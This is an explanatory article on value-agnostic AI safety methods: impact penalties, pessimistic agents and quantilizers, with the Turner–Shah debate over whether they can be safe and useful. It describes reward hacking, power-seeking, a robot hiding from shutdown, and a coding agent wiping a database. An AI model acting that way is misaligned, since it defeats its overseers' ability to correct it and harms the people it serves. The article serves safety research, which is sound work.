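# Value-agnostic safety methods: can an AI agent be cautious enough to rule out catastrophe and still be useful?

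## What value-agnostic safety methods are and what is asked of them

A value-agnostic safety method is a way to keep an AI agent from doing serious harm without relying on a description of human values. Other approaches try to write those values into the system or have it learn them from people. Value-agnostic methods instead make the agent cautious. Some penalise large effects on the world, some have the agent plan for the worst plausible case, and some limit how hard it optimises. They all aim to rule out catastrophe, meaning an outcome so bad and so lasting that it must not happen even once, while keeping the agent useful enough to be worth running. Researchers disagree about whether any one method can do both.

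### Agents, rewards and world-models

In this literature, an agent is a program that repeatedly acts and receives information about what happens. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. At each step the robot takes an action, such as moving left or lowering a mop. It then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a number its designers intend to be high when the work goes well. The history is the record of all past actions, observations and rewards. A policy is a rule that takes the history and returns the next action, or probabilities for several actions.

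The robot does not know the office exactly, so it relies on a world-model, a rule that takes the history and a possible action and returns probabilities for the robot's next observation and reward. Some designs keep many world-models, give each a weight, and adjust the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that can keep a set of world-models large enough to cover, roughly, every environment that a computer program could simulate.

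The value of a policy is the reward the agent can expect from it over time, with later rewards counting for less:

V = (1 − γ) × E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and E is the expected value, which is the average over all possible futures, each weighted by its probability in the world-model. The factor 1 − γ only keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

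Suppose the robot maximises this quantity, with γ at 0.9, and earns 1 for delivering a box to the far wall and 0 at every other step. The straight route knocks over a vase and brings the reward at r₅. A detour around the vase brings it at r₇. Leaving out the constant factor, the straight route is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the detour 0.9⁷, or 0.48, so the robot takes the straight route. It does so even if its world-model gives that route a one-in-ten chance that the robot slips and never delivers, because the route's expected value is still 0.53.

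### Why stated goals go wrong

That sum does not include the vase. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a negative reward for breaking it, but the office also has electrical sockets to short out and walls to damage, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that anyone could identify and penalise every possible disruption. An agent rewarded for only one aspect of a large environment is in effect indifferent to the rest, and may accept a major disruption in exchange for a tiny gain on its task. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be bad on average, because people may well have arranged what the agent disturbs to suit themselves.

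An agent can also earn its reward without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the designers reward the robot for finding no mess in the office, it can earn the reward by disabling its own camera.

Ordinary machines already cause harm of this kind. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. Its goal was legitimate, but its designers had left such messes out of its model of the floor. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reported that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, too quickly for most supervisors to read a warning and step in.

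Greater capability makes the gap between the stated goal and the intended one more dangerous, because a stronger agent can find more ways to raise its reward, including ways its designers never considered. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that is tasked with making money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't account for whether it crashes the market. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, compare a strict reward maximiser to a "literalist genie". They cite earlier arguments that a sufficiently capable maximiser would tamper with its reward signal or seek power over future outcomes.

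Learning is also dangerous. If the designers assume very little about the environment, an agent can be sure of finding the best policy only by eventually trying every finite sequence of actions, and some of those sequences lead to states from which it cannot recover. The cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.

Designers cannot define the set of all bad outcomes in a sufficiently complex environment, so a safeguard has to cover failures that nobody has thought to describe. Cohen and Hutter observe that if designers could define that set, they could simply hard-code an agent to avoid those outcomes.

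### Why leave human values out

One way to prevent harmful side effects is value learning, in which the system infers what people want and pursues it. If this worked completely, the learned reward would include the right penalty for every kind of damage. But it may not work, and Alex Turner, who devised one of the best-known value-agnostic methods, argues for leaving values out of a safeguard for that reason in *Reframing Impact*, a 2019 sequence of essays. Turner argues that value learning is impossible without assumptions about how people's behaviour relates to their values, and that good enough assumptions may be very hard to get. A safeguard is meant to protect people when the main plan fails. If it contained a learned model of human values, it would inherit the model's errors and fail just when people needed it.

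The argument is sound, but it shows only that such a safeguard would be worth having. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, replied in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* that he was "quite skeptical" of using impact measures to stop a powerful agent with an imperfect objective.

A more modest motive is that caution may be easier to specify than goodness. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, contrast their approach with attempts to spell out the components of a safe goal in as much detail as possible. If an AI has little effect on the world, many goals that would otherwise be unsafe become safe, even when the AI is very powerful. Naiff and Goel (2023), in their review *Low-impact agency*, add that people agree more readily about how big an event is than about whether it is good. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have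 called the invasion of Poland a large event. Naiff and Goel still think a workable definition of impact has to draw on what humans care about, so in their view the approach reduces the need to specify human values but does not remove it.

### Turner's list and its withdrawal

In 2018 Turner listed sixteen requirements for a safeguard called an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an action changes the world relative to a baseline state or action (often doing nothing). By Turner's account, no proposal at the time met all sixteen.

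One entry, value-agnosticism, excludes any quantity that an agent could work out only with detailed knowledge of human goals. It would allow the share of initially reachable states that the agent can still reach, but not a neural network's score of how much "bad change" has occurred. Besides the worry about shared failure, Turner had a practical reason for this requirement. Anyone who could build a score that reliably separated bad change from good would already have solved the original problem, because minimising that score would make an agent do what people want. The measure should also work with any goal, in any computable environment, and under any way of representing the world, so that describing the same events differently does not change the score.

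An impact measure should penalise larger effects more than smaller ones, and irreversible effects more than reversible ones. It should not make the agent harder to correct. It should also penalise plans that become dangerous if someone switches the agent off halfway; Turner compares such an agent to someone juggling bombs. People should be able to set a limit on the agent's possible impact before turning it on.

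Several entries concern perverse ways to earn a good score. Suppose an agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that will carry it to destruction. The agent lifts the vase off, collects its reward, and then puts the vase back to lower its penalty, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Turner calls this offsetting. An agent might also be "clingy" and stop other people from breaking vases, if the measure penalises it for every change in the room, or it might be "scapegoating" and get other people to break the vases for it. It might also build a successor that has no penalty, so one requirement on the list is that the measure penalise high-impact successors equally.

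Turner no longer endorses grading impact measures by this list, and said so in a note added in July 2020. In Turner's later view, people give an agent a goal, watch the results and correct the goal, and the agent can ruin this process in two ways. It can change the world so that what people want becomes unattainable or much harder to attain, or it can gain so much power that nobody can correct it. Turner counts both as catastrophes, but not harms from which people can recover. Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee instead covers any event, good or bad, that a sufficiently short computer program can recognise, provided that the trusted humans or systems guiding the agent never cause it.

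Turner's later, much shorter standard requires an impact measure to be easy to specify, to rate catastrophic plans as high-impact, and to rate reasonable plans as low-impact. The last requirement adds something missing from the 2018 list, where none of the sixteen entries requires the agent to get anything done. That omission matters because Rohin Shah, another researcher, doubts that one method can be value-agnostic, safe and useful at once.

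### Three families of method

**Penalising impact.** The designers give the agent a partial goal, such as "cross the room" (Turner's example on the podcast AXRP, 2021), and penalise it for how much it changes things relative to a baseline. In Turner's version, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the penalty measures changes in the agent's ability to achieve a set of auxiliary goals.

**Assuming the worst.** A pessimistic agent chooses the plan with the best worst case across the world-models it finds plausible. This keeps it away from most things it has never tried. Such an agent would explore very little by itself, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, a trusted human or policy that can choose the action in the agent's place.

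**Limiting optimisation.** Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which ranks the actions that a trusted source, such as a human worker, might produce by their score on the stated goal and picks at random from the best fraction. A scheme that hardly any human would try therefore remains unlikely to be picked, however well it scores.

None of these definitions describes human values, but people still have to supply a baseline, a mentor they can trust, or a source of ordinary behaviour. They also have to choose the agent's conservatism parameter, a number that sets how cautious it is. The table covers four of these parameters, and in every row a larger number means more caution. The second-to-last row is for Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent, which always considers a large loss possible even though its true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

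| Method | Parameter | At the cautious end | At the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty | λ, the weight that multiplies the penalty | The agent does nothing | It maximises its stated goal |
| Pessimistic agent | β, the share of its beliefs it must cover when it looks for the worst case | It may leave every decision to the mentor | It plans with its single most probable world-model |
| Golden Handcuffs agent | L, the size of the imagined loss | It hands over to a mentor at the slightest novelty | The imagined loss no longer restrains it |
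| Quantilizer | q, the fraction of actions it picks from | It copies the trusted source | It takes the highest-scoring action it can find |

Optimisation pressure is how strongly an agent is pushed towards its stated goal and away from ordinary behaviour, so more of it means less caution.

### Useful, competitive, and the two ends of the dial

An agent is useful if it can do tasks people want done and achieve more than doing nothing would. It is competitive if people would choose it over an agent without the safety method, which is a harder test. For example, a robot that cleans the office in four hours and never touches a vase is useful, but many offices will buy an unrestrained robot that takes one hour and breaks something once a year.

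Ebtekar and Cohen use "competitive" in a narrower sense. They prove that their agent learns to earn about as much reward as its best mentor, or more, at almost every step. An agent could meet that standard and still lose customers to a rival that outperforms every mentor. They acknowledge that their agent does not distinguish good novelty from bad, so some harmless actions are unavailable to it, and that it cannot achieve a result that requires superhuman performance if its mentors cannot.

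A robot that never leaves its charger satisfies any limit on impact, but it is useless. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore treat defining low impact as only half of their problem. The other half is keeping the impact high enough for the agent to do useful work. Inaction can also be dangerous once an agent has started a task. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box, and Naiff and Goel describe a self-driving car that does nothing as it enters a curve. For an agent with a mentor or a trusted source, full caution means deferring to the mentor or copying the source. A pessimistic agent that defers at every step saves its mentor no labour, while a quantilizer that copies a human is as useful, and as safe, as the human.

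When λ is zero, the robot is again the maximiser that drives through the vase. It may do no damage if nothing fragile is in its way, but its designers have no guarantee of that and no control over its side effects.

The hope is for something in between, which can be demanding. Naiff and Goel illustrate this with Eliezer Yudkowsky's problem of getting an AI to put two strawberries that match cell for cell on a plate, and do nothing else. Making such strawberries was far beyond human technology when they wrote, so the agent has to be very powerful and still do nothing else. Adjusting an agent towards such power is itself hazardous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that each adjustment to a quantilizer can appear to improve performance while the risk rises, until the agent fails, possibly without warning.

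## The doubt that one method can be value-agnostic, safe and useful

In 2018, Rohin Shah commented on Turner's sixteen requirements and proposed adding another. An impact measure alone should rule out every scenario in which humanity goes extinct, and still let an AI system do most of what people were already using AI for. Shah called this a weak demand, but doubted that any measure could meet it without some knowledge of human values. In the debate that followed, Shah restated the doubt as the claim that an impact measure cannot be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent any catastrophic plan) and non-trivial (loose enough for the AI to do useful things) all at once.

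Shah made a milder version of this point in the *Alignment Newsletter* in March 2019. Shah said it was hard for one method to be value-agnostic, safe and useful, and expected a strong trade-off. Designers of impact measures were clearly aiming at objectivity and safety, Shah wrote, but usually had little to say about usefulness. The passage appears in *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a discussion Turner opened to collect objections. In 2020 Shah extended the criticism to Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, writing that it was not clear a value-agnostic method could be safe enough to rule out all catastrophes and also useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

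The 2020 wording sets a higher standard than the earlier ones. An agent that does some useful things meets the 2018 standard, but to replace other techniques it has to be competitive. Someone could therefore reject the doubt in its 2018 form and accept it in its 2020 form.

Shah never claimed to have proven any version of the argument. "I certainly haven't proven this claim", Shah wrote in 2018, adding that the argument was not strong enough to convince most people. When Turner pressed the point, Shah replied that anyone who proposes an impact measure should explain why the general argument does not defeat it. Shah wanted an explanation that covered all possible cases and rested on few assumptions. Being unable to think of a case where the measure failed would not be enough, because Shah had usually looked for one already, found nothing convincing, and remained worried.

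### A penalty that forbids everything

In Shah's first argument, the agent's goal is worth at most 1, doing nothing is worth 0, and every action except inaction carries an impact penalty of 2. Any active plan then scores at most 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent provably does nothing.

Shah judged that this penalty met every requirement on Turner's list except that the measure rest on a natural, crisply defined concept. That was a little generous, because the list also requires the penalty to grow with an effect's size and irreversibility, and a constant penalty does not. Shah counted these requirements as met because an agent that never acts never does anything large or irreversible. Turner answered that the penalty does not satisfy the list because it fails the naturalness requirement. Shah replied that "anything other than inaction is impact" is arguably a natural idea, and that naturalness is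 in any case a matter of taste, while the penalty is bad regardless of taste.

Shah was right about the list, and Turner's later standard supplies what was missing. But the example shows only that a method can easily be both objective and safe if it doesn't have to be useful. It gives no reason to think that making the method useful must make it less objective or less safe.

### If people had prized winning at Go

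The AlphaGo example is meant to give that reason. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Shah pointed out that people could have valued human superiority at games very highly, in which case AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. If a measure contains no information about values, it is unclear how it could rule out AlphaGo in that case and allow it in ours.

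Suppose another world is physically like ours, except that its people care about human supremacy at Go above almost everything else. Let M be a value-agnostic measure and let *a* be the act of building AlphaGo. Because M ignores values, M(*a*) is the same in both worlds. Any limit on M therefore either permits a catastrophe in the other world or forbids something harmless and useful in ours.

Turner replied that human goals are not of this form. A low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, for instance by switching it off. Real catastrophes, unlike benign events, destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, and a measure could detect this difference without any information about which goals people have. Shah granted that the example was extreme and that people probably have no such goals.

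Wei Dai, another participant, thought they might, because people might want never to cause an instance of extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation, and that goal resembles "never let an AI defeat humans at Go". Turner conceded that impact measures do nothing about suffering inside an agent's own computations, but treated this as a separate problem. Turner also doubted that "never" describes what people want. If it did, a single past instance anywhere would already have partly ruined the universe for good. This answer depends on counting only irrecoverable losses as catastrophes, so someone who thinks that certain acts must not happen even once, whatever can be repaired afterwards, has no reason to accept it.

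The two-worlds argument has a further weakness. It is valid if a measure has to be safe for every set of values people might have had, but engineers need a measure that is safe for the values people do have. A household fuse prevents fires without containing any description of what humans want. It would be a poor safeguard for beings who enjoyed house fires, but that is no reason for people not to use it. Someone did choose the fuse's rating with human interests in mind, and whether such choices bring values back into a supposedly value-free method is a separate dispute.

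The other weakness is that the two worlds would not stay physically alike, because people who prized supremacy at Go would object to AlphaGo and try to shut it down. Turner relied on a similar effect, which the exchange called approval. If an agent predicts that people will switch it off, it also predicts losing its ability to achieve things, and AUP penalises that change. The penalty therefore depends on human values through human behaviour, even though nobody has specified those values.

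Shah welcomed this but thought it covered only part of the problem. Disapproval can stop an agent from doing what people hate, but it cannot get the agent to do what they want. If an asteroid were on its way, the agent could not deflect it, even if it knew people would want it to. Shah added that a method becomes less value-agnostic the more it relies on approval. Turner disagreed because the method does not need a learned model of values as an input. Both statements are true because they use "value-agnostic" differently. Turner is describing what the designers put in, while Shah is describing what the agent's behaviour depends on.

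### The elder-care robot

Turner complained that Shah's criticism looked unfalsifiable, since after any disaster a critic could say that the event had obviously been high-impact. Turner asked for a terrible scenario with low objective impact, and said nobody had yet named a goal that an AUP agent could not pursue with low impact.

Shah made a self-described weak claim about the goal "design an elder-care robot". Either an AUP agent cannot do this in a low-impact way, or its penalty is loose enough that the same agent, given some other goal, would carry out a plan that ends in catastrophe. Shah's reasons were that a design for such a robot could help people work out how to build a dangerous AI, that impact and value are fairly different, and that AUP penalises everything by amounts that are hard to predict.

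These are only reasons for suspicion, since Shah named no catastrophic plan and said it was probably impossible to produce a concrete case in which things clearly fail. Whether the example works also depends on who counts as the cause. Turner later took up a similar worry and argued that if people use what they learned from a low-impact AI to build a high-impact one, they are responsible. That is a fair judgement of blame, but a safeguard meant to prevent catastrophes altogether has still failed if its output leads to one.

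A formal result from October 2026 bears on this case. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, study an AI that gives advice to a defender and an attacker, whose interests are exactly opposed, without knowing which of them is asking. They prove that three conditions cannot all hold:

- The advice always lets the defender work out her best strategy.
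- In at least one game, the attacker still cannot work out his.
- Both players get the same advice.

The proof uses the fact that, in almost all games of this kind, anyone who has the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving linear equations, which is much easier than finding it from scratch. The attacker is at least as good at computing as the defender, so he can use any advice that lets her find her best strategy to work out his own. A published robot design is similar to such advice, because its author cannot control who learns from it.

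The conflict weakens if the AI may withhold information. Another of their games has four equally likely states of the world. If the AI always reveals the state, the defender's expected payoff stays at 1/2, the same as without advice. If it reveals the state in only two of the four cases and sends the same uninformative message in the others, the payoff rises to 3/4. An agent might likewise publish only the harmless parts of a design. But it would have to know which readers to favour, and Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge the objection that such an AI presupposes some success at aligning it with human values. This way around the elder-care problem therefore gives up objectivity, as Shah would predict.

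### The intuition underneath

When asked for the basis of the 2019 statement, Shah pointed to Daniel Filan's answer in the discussion Turner had opened. Filan argued that any plan that involves turning on a computer to do something important changes the physical world enormously. The computer's heat moves air molecules, which changes later weather. People wait for a program to finish, so they meet different people and have different children. The physical effects of a harmless plan are therefore as vast as those of a disastrous one. Filan thought a measure could tell the two apart only if it represented the world in nearly the way humans do when they judge it. Getting such a representation may take as much human input as value learning, and designers who had it could do value learning directly.

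This explains why Shah expects a trade-off. If harmless and disastrous plans get similar scores, no limit on the score will separate them. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who designs impact measures, shares this worry and suggested limiting what the agent can perceive. An agent that cannot detect air molecules will not count changes in their positions as an effect, but it might also fail to detect a poisonous gas.

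Filan called the view more of an impression than a belief, and could not rule out that a good method exists. Turner objected that the argument does not apply to AUP, which scores changes in what an agent can achieve and does not compare physical states. That answers the point about air molecules, which have little effect on anyone's abilities, but it doesn't show that a score based on ability separates good plans from catastrophic ones.

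### Turner's general reply

More broadly, Turner objected that Shah's claim was too confident. It covers every possible impact measure, and people often mistake "I don't presently see how to do it" for "it really can't be done". Turner thought such beliefs had slowed the field, and pointed out that AUP was two months' work by one person. Turner also argued that an AI that only does small things should not need a full specification of human values, even though building such an AI can sound like listing everything people dislike.

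Turner later suggested, with low confidence, a different conflict, in which designers may have to choose two of three things: large effects, no fixed ontology, and few or no assumptions about values. A fixed ontology is a set of objects and properties, such as people, vases and rooms, chosen in advance for the agent to use in describing the world. An agent with no fixed ontology and few value assumptions might still achieve small good effects, and Turner hoped AUP would show how. An agent with a good ontology might achieve large good effects and avoid catastrophe while assuming little about human preferences.

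Turner's second combination, if anyone could build it, would refute Shah. It would also partly support Filan, because choosing to represent the world in terms of, say, people and houses already builds in much of what humans care about. The first combination sacrifices usefulness, since an agent limited to small effects can't do many of the tasks for which people want powerful AI. Turner has since come to think that Shah's three criteria are about right as a guide, and is not optimistic about using impact measures for advanced systems that are meant to have large effects.

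### A weaker requirement

Krakovna accepts Shah's conclusion but denies that it matters much. On AXRP in 2021, she agreed that an impact measure probably can't be both value-agnostic and useful. She cited Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool as it moves. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the spill is a loss if the water is special in some way, and only information about human preferences distinguishes the two cases. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) likewise concludes that existing measures still need some notion of value.

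In Turner's discussion, Krakovna had proposed a replacement criterion that designing the measure should be easier than learning human values in general. Her example was a method from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), which infers people's preferences from how they have already arranged their surroundings, without asking them for further input. In one test, Alice has been keeping a battery-powered toy train running. Two value-free penalties treat putting a battery in the train as a side effect, so agents using them let the train stop when their stated goal does not mention it. An agent using the inference method infers from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wants the train to keep running, so it replaces the battery.

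The same paper describes a test in which both value-free penalties protect a vase and the inference method does not. The vase stands on the robot's route but far from any route that Alice would have taken. She never had to avoid it, so its survival is not evidence of her wishes. Easily obtained information about values can therefore make an agent more useful but leave it less safe in places where people have never acted, and a powerful agent may spend much of its time in such places.

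Naiff and Goel give two reasons why learning what counts as impact could be easier than learning values as a whole. First, the measure has to be accurate enough to steer the agent towards low-impact actions, but small errors among those actions matter little. Second, where people disagree, designers can be conservative and count an act as impactful if it is impactful to any human. But this rule would forbid AlphaGo if even one person prized human supremacy at Go, and with billions of people it might forbid nearly everything.

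The point about small errors also has a limit. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a world with finitely many outcomes, none of which people regard as perfect. They prove that an objective can be catastrophic even if it scores only one outcome wrongly. In their railway example, an agent controls two switches, and its scores match people's for three of the four settings. It gives the fourth, a crash, a score of 1 where people give it 0, and a strong enough optimiser will choose the crash. The theorem does not establish how often training would produce such an error, and it concerns agents that optimise without limit. For a partly learned impact measure, it suggests that the dangerous mistake is scoring a catastrophe as low-impact, which Naiff and Goel's tolerance for small errors does not cover.

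Krakovna was herself less sure in 2021 that the weaker criterion could be met. She did not know whether a measure informed by preferences would be easier to build than general value learning. One possible advantage she mentioned was that people might find a reward function with a separate low-impact term easier to interpret.

### What would settle the question

A proof of Shah's claim could take the same form as the proof of Mattsson and colleagues' theorem. They define each property exactly, show that any two can be achieved together, and then derive a contradiction from all three. It is easy to show that any two of Shah's properties can be achieved together. An agent that does nothing is objective and safe, an unrestrained maximiser is objective and often useful, and a system that had learned human values perfectly would be safe and useful.

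The hard part is defining objectivity. A table listing every acceptable action would contain no statement about what people want, yet whoever compiled it would have packed those wants into it. A proof therefore needs to limit how much information about human preferences a method may carry in any form. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure that information in bits. They consider a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed objective defined over outcomes, and prove that if its results are to stay above a safety threshold, then

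I ≥ D / p

Here, I is the number of bits of information the objective contains about people's true preferences. p is the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one specified outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows with the gap between the safety threshold and the value people would get if the agent maximised an arbitrary objective. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, maximising an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, and p is one in a million. Then D is about 2.3 bits, and the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits, which is less than a typical digital photograph. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice. For a coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion that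 a safe objective requires an impractical amount of information depends on these estimates as much as on the theorem.

The theorem comes closest to proving Shah's claim, but its assumptions exclude much of what is in dispute. The basic version assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version relaxes this assumption within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Turner rejects the assumption in his reply to the Go example, arguing that catastrophes have something in common, the loss of people's ability to get what they want, and that a measure could detect this loss without a list. The theorem also requires that, once people's preferences are given, the objective does not depend on the environment. The bound therefore does not cover a penalty that compares the agent's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing,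 because that penalty depends on the environment.

Marklund and colleagues also prove, in the optimists' favour, that a little information can help if the agent is weak enough. For any nonzero number of bits the designers supply, there is an objective and a level of optimisation pressure at which the agent does better on average than the best policy chosen without knowing the environment or people's preferences. The result needs a mild condition, that some of the policies that look equally good without that knowledge really are better than others. The theorem doesn't contradict Shah, because the gain may be tiny and an agent that beats the baseline on average can still cause a disaster.

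A single method could refute this doubt. Its definition would have to contain little or no information about preferences, a theorem would have to rule out catastrophes in every case within a broad class, and the agent would have to do worthwhile work at the same setting for which the theorem holds. Experiments in small simulated worlds cannot prove such a theorem, though Krakovna thought that testing impact measures in richer ones, such as Atari games, was the most informative way to learn how severe the trade-off is. Cohen and Hutter have a theorem of roughly the right kind, but Cohen has said it is unclear how useful their agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident that it is safe.

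## The case for penalising an agent's impact on the world

Turner replied to Shah that real catastrophes destroy the ability to achieve many different goals, so an impact measure can detect them without information about values. In an essay on his website, TurnTrout, he calls such events objective catastrophes. An asteroid strike is one, because it would stop people, trout and a paperclip-making robot from getting almost anything they want.

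### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

An AI has no obvious reason to ruin people's prospects as an asteroid would. Turner proposes one in the catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that the best way to pursue an unaligned goal tends to lead to catastrophe because the agent benefits from seeking power. A goal is unaligned if an agent could pursue it perfectly and still not do what people want. Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner gives the example of a newcomer who seizes a settlement, fortifies it and surrounds it with hired guards. This lets the newcomer do more with the land but leaves the settlers able to do very little with it, even if the newcomer has nothing against them.

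The conjecture follows from two claims. The first is that people who keep control over the future can still reach a good outcome, so they have not suffered a catastrophe. The second is that an agent realistically has a reason to take that control only if more power would serve its own goal. If both are true, an agent with no incentive to gain power has no incentive to cause a catastrophe.

Nobody has proved this. The nearest theorems, which Turner described on AXRP, concern simplified environments in which the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action. They show, roughly, that if going right leaves more possible outcomes open than going left, then going right is optimal for most goals drawn at random. Even in these environments, agents do not always maximise power. For example, a traveller who can already teleport to every place on Earth except one will seldom spend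 time upgrading the teleporter. The theorems also do not establish whether the goals of real AI systems resemble random draws, or whether an agent that keeps its options open must take options away from people.

Turner admits exceptions to the conjecture. A goal best achieved by doing nothing is unaligned but harmless, and an AI that mismanages a power grid could trigger a nuclear war without seeking power. The conjecture also covers only a single capable AI, not harms that arise because many people deploy such agents. Turner has since added a warning to the essay because the essay treats reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals, which Turner now regards as a serious misconception about how training works.

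Krakovna was not convinced by the conjecture. Pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could be catastrophic without anyone taking over the world. She imagined an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory and accidentally lets one escape, which could kill most life on Earth without the AI gaining any power. This is a good counterexample to the conjecture, but it is weaker evidence against the broader idea that catastrophes change abilities, since such a pandemic would destroy people's ability to do almost anything. A method that penalises only gains in power needs the conjecture, but one that also penalises losses can rely on a weaker assumption.

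### From lost states to lost abilities

Some older safety methods required an agent to remain able to return to its starting state. Under a penalty of that kind, an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing more for breaking a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replaced the all-or-nothing test with an average over every state the world could be in:

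D = average over all states y of max(R(b, y) − R(x, y), 0)

Here x is the current state, b is the baseline state, and R(x, y) measures how easily the agent could get from x to y. R(x, y) is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if y is out of reach. With a discount of 0.99 per step, it is about 0.90 if y is ten steps away. This measure, called relative reachability, counts only losses and ignores states that have become easier to reach.

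In one test level, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the agent can later push it back. Neither move is exactly reversible, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. The older test therefore gives both moves the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shortest route. Relative reachability penalises the corner move more, because the agent can no longer reach any state with the box elsewhere. Averaged over 20 runs, agents with this penalty came close to the best possible score. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues had tried eight weights and kept the one that did best on a performance score the agent could not observe, which designers would not have outside a test level.

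The designers subtract the penalty from the reward, so the agent can still take irreversible actions when the reward outweighs the penalty. An agent making an omelette will break the eggs it needs because the reward for the omelette is large, but it will not break a vase to take a shortcut because the gain is too small.

Exact relative reachability is impractical outside small simulated worlds because the agent has to know how easily it could get from each state to every other. A world with a thousand states has about a million pairs of states to consider. The measure also weights every state equally, although people care about some far more than others.

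### How AUP scores an action

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner first proposed on TurnTrout in 2018, defines impact as change in the ability to achieve goals rather than change in states. Making one paperclip has a low impact because it leaves the agent nearly all its energy for other things, while turning the planet into paperclips has a high impact because it permanently uses up that energy. An agent can also have a high impact by becoming more capable, for instance by developing a powerful algorithm that would help with almost any goal.

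Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, turned this into a formula that a learning agent can use. The designers give the agent its task reward R and a set of auxiliary goals, each of which is another reward function. The agent does not pursue the auxiliary goals. It only keeps track of how well it could pursue them. For each goal i it estimates Qᵢ(s, a), the discounted reward it could collect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then did as well as possible. It compares this with Qᵢ(s, ∅), where ∅ means doing nothing for one step:

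Penalty = sum over all goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale = sum over all goals i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Score = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty / Scale

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals. After doing nothing, the agent could still earn 10 for the first and 4 for the second. After the action, it could earn 12 and 3. The penalty is 2 + 1 = 3, and the scale is 10 + 4 = 14. If the action earns a task reward of 1, its score is 1 − 3/14, or 0.79, at λ = 1 and 1 − 15/14, or −0.07, at λ = 5. Doing nothing has no penalty and, in this example, no reward, so it scores 0. The agent therefore acts when λ is below 14/3, or about 4.7, and does nothing when λ is above it.

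Dividing by the scale makes the units irrelevant. If the designers doubled every auxiliary reward, the penalty would double to 6 and the scale to 28, so the score would stay the same. Relative reachability is roughly the special case that has one auxiliary reward for each state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and counts only losses.

The auxiliary goals can be random because different goals tend to depend on the same things. Paint spilled on a factory floor interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and damage to expensive equipment makes it harder to make any of the products the equipment is used for. An agent that stays able to achieve many arbitrary goals will therefore probably stay able to achieve the correct one, which its designers can give it once they notice that they gave it the wrong one. When Turner published the method, he had only intuitive reasons to expect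 this, and he began the work on power partly to find out why it would be true.

The formula measures the agent's abilities, although the people around it are the ones who need protection. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that a broken vase is bad because its owner can no longer display it, whatever the robot can do. Turner replied that what a human can do is hard to specify, while a robot's possible actions are already known. If people can still correct the robot, and it can still do what they want, the robot's abilities set a rough lower limit on what people can get. So the measure depends on people staying in control of the agent, which is one thing a safeguard is supposed to ensure.

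### Why gains count as well as losses

Turner and colleagues had shutdown in mind when they penalised an agent for becoming more able to do things, even things people want. Suppose a factory robot predicts that its operators will switch it off unless it hides. It can achieve nothing once it is off, so hiding raises its ability to achieve every auxiliary goal. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding. A penalty on any change heavily penalises hiding, and it also gives the robot no reason to switch itself off when nobody has asked it to.

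Turner's 2018 version summed the penalty over every goal that a computer program can express, giving shorter programs more weight. For that version, he proved on TurnTrout that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without also changing its ability to achieve some other goal. An agent therefore can't gain power for its own purposes without incurring some penalty. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum penalty, and it doesn't apply when the designers use only a few random goals.

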